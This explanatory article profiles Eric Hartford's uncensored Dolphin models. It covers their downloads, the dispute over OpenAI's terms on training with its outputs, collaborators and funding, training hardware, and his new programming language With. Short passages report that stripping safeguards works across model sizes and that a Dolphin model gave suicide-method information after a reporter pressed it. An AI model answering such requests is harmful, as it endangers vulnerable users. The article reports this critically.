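Dolphin's Mixtral models have lasted the longest. Ollama counted 580,500 downloads of them by June 2025 and 815,400 by January 2026, a rise of 40% in about seven months, even though the models were by then one to two years old and much better free models were available. People may have kept using them out of habit, or because guides and programs still pointed to them. The count includes repeat downloads, such as those by automated systems that reinstall the model, so it doesn't measure the number of users.

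The Venice Edition's Hugging Face page, dphn's *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition*, showed 413 likes in March 2026. Likes are a poor measure of its use, because most people talk to it through Venice and never visit that page.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that a few providers account for most downloads of uncensored models. The top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads, and the top 20 for nearly 86%. He also found that a model's size made no difference to how well removing its safeguards worked. Some 14B models complied at least as often as 70B ones. The 405B Dolphin may know far more than the 8B one, but size alone is no reason to expect it to refuse less.

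None of these figures measures quality. The claims that Dolphin is smart or good at coding come from its makers, and Ollama's promotional description of the Mixtral versions as excelling at code is not based on a test.

### OpenAI's terms

Hartford offered the first Dolphin dataset for commercial use, but its answers came from OpenAI's models. In terms dated 14 March 2023, more than three months before Hartford's announcement, OpenAI (2023) had prohibited customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The announcement didn't mention this restriction.

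OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) still include the ban for individual users. A similar clause for business customers allows them to train competing models only under a "Permitted Exception".

Hartford took up the question on 1 November 2024 in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, after a change to the terms had set off arguments online. He reasoned that terms of use are a contract, so they bind only the person who agreed to them, and that OpenAI gives that person ownership of the output. The owner can therefore publish the output under Apache 2.0, he argued, and anyone who downloads it can train any model they like, because they never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

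Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, largely agree with him about the people who download the data. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they explain that copyright and patents can be enforced against everybody, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. OpenAI doesn't claim to own its models' answers, so it has no property right to enforce against people who get those answers from another user.

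They also doubt that the ban would hold up even against OpenAI's own customers. State law governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides it, under a doctrine called preemption, when a contract recreates control that copyright deliberately withholds. The lyrics website Genius lost a case against Google on this ground in 2022. Genius had accused Google of breaching its terms by copying lyrics from its pages, but it didn't own the lyrics, and the appeals court held that copyright law preempted the claim. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, used similar reasoning when X, formerly Twitter, sued a company for collecting public posts that X didn't own.

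OpenAI's position looks much the same, since courts would probably find that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. Its terms for individuals also specify California law and San Francisco courts, though an arbitrator would hear most disputes. But Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and some appeals courts are much more willing to enforce such contracts. Henderson and Lemley are predicting what judges would do, and they also think such bans ought to fail, because AI companies train on other people's writing and call it fair use, then forbid others to train on their models' answers.

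Hartford's argument is much stronger for the people who use his dataset than for Hartford himself, because by his account the ban does apply to the person who generated the data. He used GPT-4 himself to generate the conversations on which he trained Samantha. For Dolphin he set out to collect the data and train the models, so either he or a collaborator presumably had the account with OpenAI. It would also be hard to deny that Dolphin competes with OpenAI's models, since dphn describes it as a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT.

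In practice he seems to have faced little legal risk. Henderson and Lemley found that no model maker had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, and that the only enforcement had been the suspension of some accounts. A company might have a claim against the first user for passing the output on, but AI companies generally allow sharing, and OpenAI would struggle to show what it had lost.

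The same reasoning weakens the Apache license. An open-source license grants permission, on certain conditions, to use something the licensor owns. OpenAI assigns its customers its rights in the output, "if any". If there are none, Hartford had no copyright in GPT-4's answers to license. Companies can probably train on Dolphin's data without needing his permission, because nobody owns the answers.

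## Who worked with Hartford, who paid, and what does he do now?

### The people behind Dolphin

When Hartford announced the Dolphin dataset in July 2023, he thanked a "motley crew" of engineers: Wing Lian and NanoBit of the OpenAccess AI Collective, Rohan, Teknium, Pankaj Mathur and Tom Jobbins. He specified only Jobbins's contribution, "quantizing and amplifying". Under the name TheBloke, Jobbins made compressed copies of other people's models so they would fit on ordinary computers. In his guides to running Dolphin at home, Hartford directed readers to those copies.

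The rest is guesswork based on what these people did elsewhere. Lian and NanoBit's collective published Axolotl, the program Hartford later used to fine-tune Dolphin on Mixtral. Mathur had just released some small Orca-style models, and Teknium was training models on GPT-4's answers, so both had experience that Dolphin needed. Hartford didn't give Rohan's surname. He also thanked two mentors, Kilkonie and EdenCoder.

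The team changed with almost every version. Hartford and Fernandes share the credit for Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2, and Ben Gitter and BlouseJury helped curate and train Dolphin 3.0. None of the engineers from July 2023 appears in the main credits of either version.

### Cognitive Computations and Quixi AI

Hartford didn't mention an organization in his July 2023 announcement, and he put the dataset under his personal Hugging Face account. The name Cognitive Computations was in use by about the end of that year, when the page for Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2 sent readers to a chat server called cognitivecomputations. Hartford's blog also had that name for a time.

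Cognitive Computations listed nine core values on its Hugging Face page, including "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations". The group was listed as a community, not a company, but account owners choose that label themselves, so it doesn't show whether anyone ever registered a company under the name.

The account's membership was loose. In mid-2025 it had nearly 100 members, far more than the handful credited on any one Dolphin release. They included Lian, NanoBit, Jobbins and someone using the name Frank Sinatra. By then dphn, the account that now publishes Dolphin, was updating models there.

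Hartford used the name Quixi before his group, Cognitive Computations, adopted it. In late December 2024 he was updating a partly trained Dolphin 3.0 under an account called quixi, while his profile still linked to Cognitive Computations. The group had become Quixi AI by the time he was posting converted copies of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model released in July 2025, so it probably changed its name in the summer or autumn of that year.

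The group's page gives no reason for it, but the timing suggests that the reason was Dolphin leaving. Quixi AI's *Dolphin 3.0* collection links to models that now belong to dphn. Hartford's early uncensored models, such as WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, stayed with Quixi AI.

Hartford's operation is now smaller. Quixi AI has 112 models and 38 datasets, and many of its recent models are conversions of other companies' work, including a 16-bit copy of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 and several compressed versions of a 1B Llama. The Kimi copy had 102 downloads. Hartford is still interested in refusals. The datasets include "refusal-taxonomy", with 62 entries, and "china-refusals", with about 10,000 examples.

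### Who runs Dolphin now

Dolphin's current team is "Luke as CEO plus five technical operators", according to an undated company investor presentation. The team wants to build a network in which people with gaming computers run AI models on their idle graphics cards in return for a cryptocurrency token called POD. People had connected more than 800 cards to a trial version.

Dolphin's *Whitepaper · Vision* describes the project as a DAO, an organization whose token holders vote on its decisions. It has no shares, and all its revenue is supposed to go towards buying back its token, POD, which would support the token's price. Neither document mentions Hartford. He could still hold tokens or give advice, but there is no sign that he runs the project.

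It still depends on his work. The whitepaper's case for uncensored models copies his May 2023 essay almost word for word, including the toaster example, without naming him. The paper also claims over 5 million downloads a month, 4.6 million of them for a single model, Dolphin 2.9.1 Yi 34B. Hartford was still leading the series when that model came out, before Dolphin 3.0. Such a high figure for one old model probably comes mostly from automated systems, so it is weak evidence of the demand that the presentation is meant to show investors.

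### Rented machines and a grant

Hartford started out training models on rented hardware, using Microsoft's Azure cloud service in the spring of 2023. He trained Based-30b in three to four hours on a machine with four 80 GB Nvidia A100 cards.

Training every parameter of a 30B model takes about 480 GB of memory, so Hartford used DeepSpeed, a Microsoft program that divides the work among several cards. His settings also kept the parameters, their more precise copies and the running averages, about 420 GB, in the computer's ordinary memory. DeepSpeed copied parameters to the cards only when the calculation reached them. This slows training, but it let him use a machine he could afford. For a 65B Samantha, he planned to quantize the model and train only a LoRA.

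His first named sponsor was chirper.ai, a social network for AI characters, which he thanked in July 2023 for money and mentorship. He didn't say how much money.

On 30 August 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) started a grant program for open-source AI developers. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) explained in *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* that these were grants, not investments, so that developers could keep working without pressure to make a profit. They listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work that made models more useful. The firm didn't disclose the amounts.

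Hartford told 404 Media that a16z paid for Dolphin's computing and had no control over the project. Its only condition was that it could decide whether he should thank it when the model came out. It also planned a dinner for the people it funded, hoping it would lead to some startup ideas. As a startup investor, a16z has an interest in meeting founders early, but that doesn't mean it directed Hartford's work.

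404 Media objected to what the firm had chosen to support. When its reporter asked a Dolphin model based on Llama 2 about methods of suicide, the model first gave a warning and a hotline number but answered when the reporter insisted, whereas ChatGPT declined.

The program also helped Dolphin indirectly by supporting Lian's Axolotl, the software Hartford used to train his models. *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) introduced a second group of recipients in December 2023, and Best of AI's summary of the announcement includes Axolotl among them.

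### Servers in the garage

After the first Dolphin 13B flopped, Hartford still had some of the grant to spend, and he decided to buy computers instead of renting them. He wanted machines that he could go on using after Dolphin. In November 2023 Hartford described a plan for eight servers in his garage, four with eight AMD MI100 cards each and four with eight Nvidia RTX 4090s each. He meant to limit every card to 300 watts and give each pair of servers its own circuit and air conditioner:

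| | Two servers | Eight servers |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 16 | 64 |
| Power for the cards | 4.8 kW | 19.2 kW |
| Capacity of the server circuits | 12 kW | 48 kW |
| Capacity of the air conditioners | 7.3 kW | 29.3 kW |

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the air conditioners have to remove about as much heat as the servers use in power. On these figures, each pair has 2.5 kW of cooling left for processors, fans and other parts, which is reasonable. The plan's circuit breakers add up to 320 amps, while a typical American home has a 200-amp supply. The real load would have been well below 320 amps, but Hartford knew he would need more electrical work before he could turn everything on. Running the cards alone day and night would cost about $2,000 a month at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

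He started with two servers at a time. The first ones were refurbished and came with four MI100s each, and he connected them to his home network with cheap wireless adapters. The RTX 4090s were too big for the cases. He called the purchase "a killer deal" and highly recommended the dealer, Rhino Technology.

It is unclear whether he ever ran all eight. Six weeks later he had moved to San Francisco, and a smaller computer with two RTX 3090s was still packed. He did get something lasting out of the money, since the Dolphin 3.0 page thanks a16z for helping him start his "homelab".

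### Borrowed machines

From 2024, Hartford relied heavily on companies that lent him hardware. In March 2024 he thanked TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD chips, for access to its "excellent servers".

AMD's cards were difficult to use because most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on its own cards, while AMD has a rival system called ROCm. To fine-tune a model with Axolotl, Hartford had to rewrite a function in DeepSpeed, use a volunteer's version of the program that handles 4-bit training, and remove a component that wouldn't install. He considered himself "marginally successful". He thanked TensorWave but warned that training on its AMD hardware still took two to three times as long as on comparable Nvidia cards.

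Hartford trained Dolphin 3.0 on Nvidia cards. He and his colleagues credit Crusoe Cloud with providing 16 L40S cards, Akash with eight H100s and Lazarus with 16 H100s. Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, ran the models that labeled the data. The team called its service "excellent and fast".

Hartford returned to AMD hardware in a guide published on 1 January 2026. His sponsor this time was Hot Aisle, which rents out AMD's MI300X cards. A single borrowed server with eight of these cards had 1,536 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 1,800 GB for the entire 64-card cluster planned for the garage.

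Hartford found the MI300X "a nightmare" when he first used it, with crashes hours into a training run, but 18 months later he found it "a joy to work with". In the guide, he still tells readers to compile an old version of the 4-bit program. He also criticizes Axolotl's developers because their program overwrote the packages he had carefully installed and because, he complained, they assumed that everybody used Nvidia.

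Hartford was open about the sponsorship, but parts of the guide are close to advertising. He quoted Hot Aisle's price of $1.99 per card per hour, called its rates reasonable, and said developers could get free credits, adding "tell them Eric sent you". At that price, a full server costs about $2,700 a week, so the loan was valuable to him. In 2024 he had compared AMD's speed with Nvidia's. This guide doesn't, although a reader deciding what to rent would need that comparison.

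### His employer and his title

Hartford had left Microsoft by September 2023, when 404 Media called him a former employee. It is not clear who has employed him since. In his October 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he wrote that his views were not those of "my employer" but did not name the employer.

Hartford has worked with at least one AI company, Abacus.AI. *Liberated-Qwen1.5-14B*, a 2024 fine-tune of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was "brought to you by AbacusAI and Eric Hartford" and is in Abacus.AI's account. It includes Hartford's first-person description of doing the fine-tuning. This shows that he collaborated with the company, but not that he was an employee.

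Three months after mentioning an employer, Hartford described himself in the Hot Aisle guide as an independent researcher "without VC funding or corporate backing". The two statements are compatible if he had a job and trained models on the side. But the second is a stretch, because a venture capital firm had helped pay for his servers and several companies had lent him machines or given him money, although no investor is reported to have owned part of his work.

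By May 2026 Hartford was calling himself an "AI Scientist" without connecting the title to any company or university, so it describes his work rather than a position.

### With and Crux

Hartford's newest project is With, a programming language he presented on 11 May 2026. He wants it to replace Python in AI, among other uses. Python is pleasant to write but slow, so AI programs written in it pass heavy calculations to libraries in faster languages, usually through a framework called PyTorch. Hartford considers this arrangement bloated and too dependent on Nvidia's CUDA software. He had seen many examples of these problems during two years of repairing software for AMD cards.

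The programming language With compiles directly to machine code, which makes it suitable for fast programs. Hartford is building Crux, a machine-learning framework, on top of it. A Crux program would describe a calculation without specifying the hardware, so users could move it from a graphics card to an ordinary processor by changing the settings. He put off describing Crux in detail.

The main design decision in With is that ordinary code can't store references inside larger data structures. A reference lets one part of a program use data that another part holds. If that data disappears while something still refers to it, the program may crash or read nonsense. Rust, a language designed to prevent this, sometimes requires programmers to mark how long a reference remains valid. With has no such markings because of its restriction on storing references.

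Suppose a program reads a book and has to remember where each chapter begins. In Rust, it could keep a reference to the text of each chapter. In With, it would keep the page numbers or copy the chapters. Hartford admits that this rules out some things Rust can do. Page numbers can also go out of date. If the program loads a new edition, page 112 still exists but may hold the wrong text. The program would then give a wrong answer without crashing, and the compiler can't catch the mistake.

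With has got further than most hobby languages. Its compiler is written in With. After every change, the compiler builds a new copy of itself, that copy builds another, and the two copies must be identical byte for byte. This is a good test of consistency, but a compiler can reproduce its own bugs in each copy and still pass. PCRE2, a widely used library for searching text, is a harder test. With's conversion tool turned the library's 73,000 lines of C into about 160,000 lines of With, and Hartford reports that the result passes PCRE2's own tests, which other people wrote.

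The language is free to use under the MIT License, but it is unfinished and its rules are still changing. Hartford won't call it complete until it has an interactive prompt and a notebook, which Python programmers use to try out ideas a few lines at a time. His example programs search a log file, answer a web request and open a game window. None trains or runs an AI model, and he gave no speed measurements.

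Hartford himself pointed out the bigger obstacle, which is that people keep using Python because so many libraries already exist for it. Programs written in With can use C libraries directly, which will help with games and databases. But AI researchers would have to give up PyTorch and the code they have built on it, and in May 2026 Hartford was still building the framework meant to replace PyTorch.
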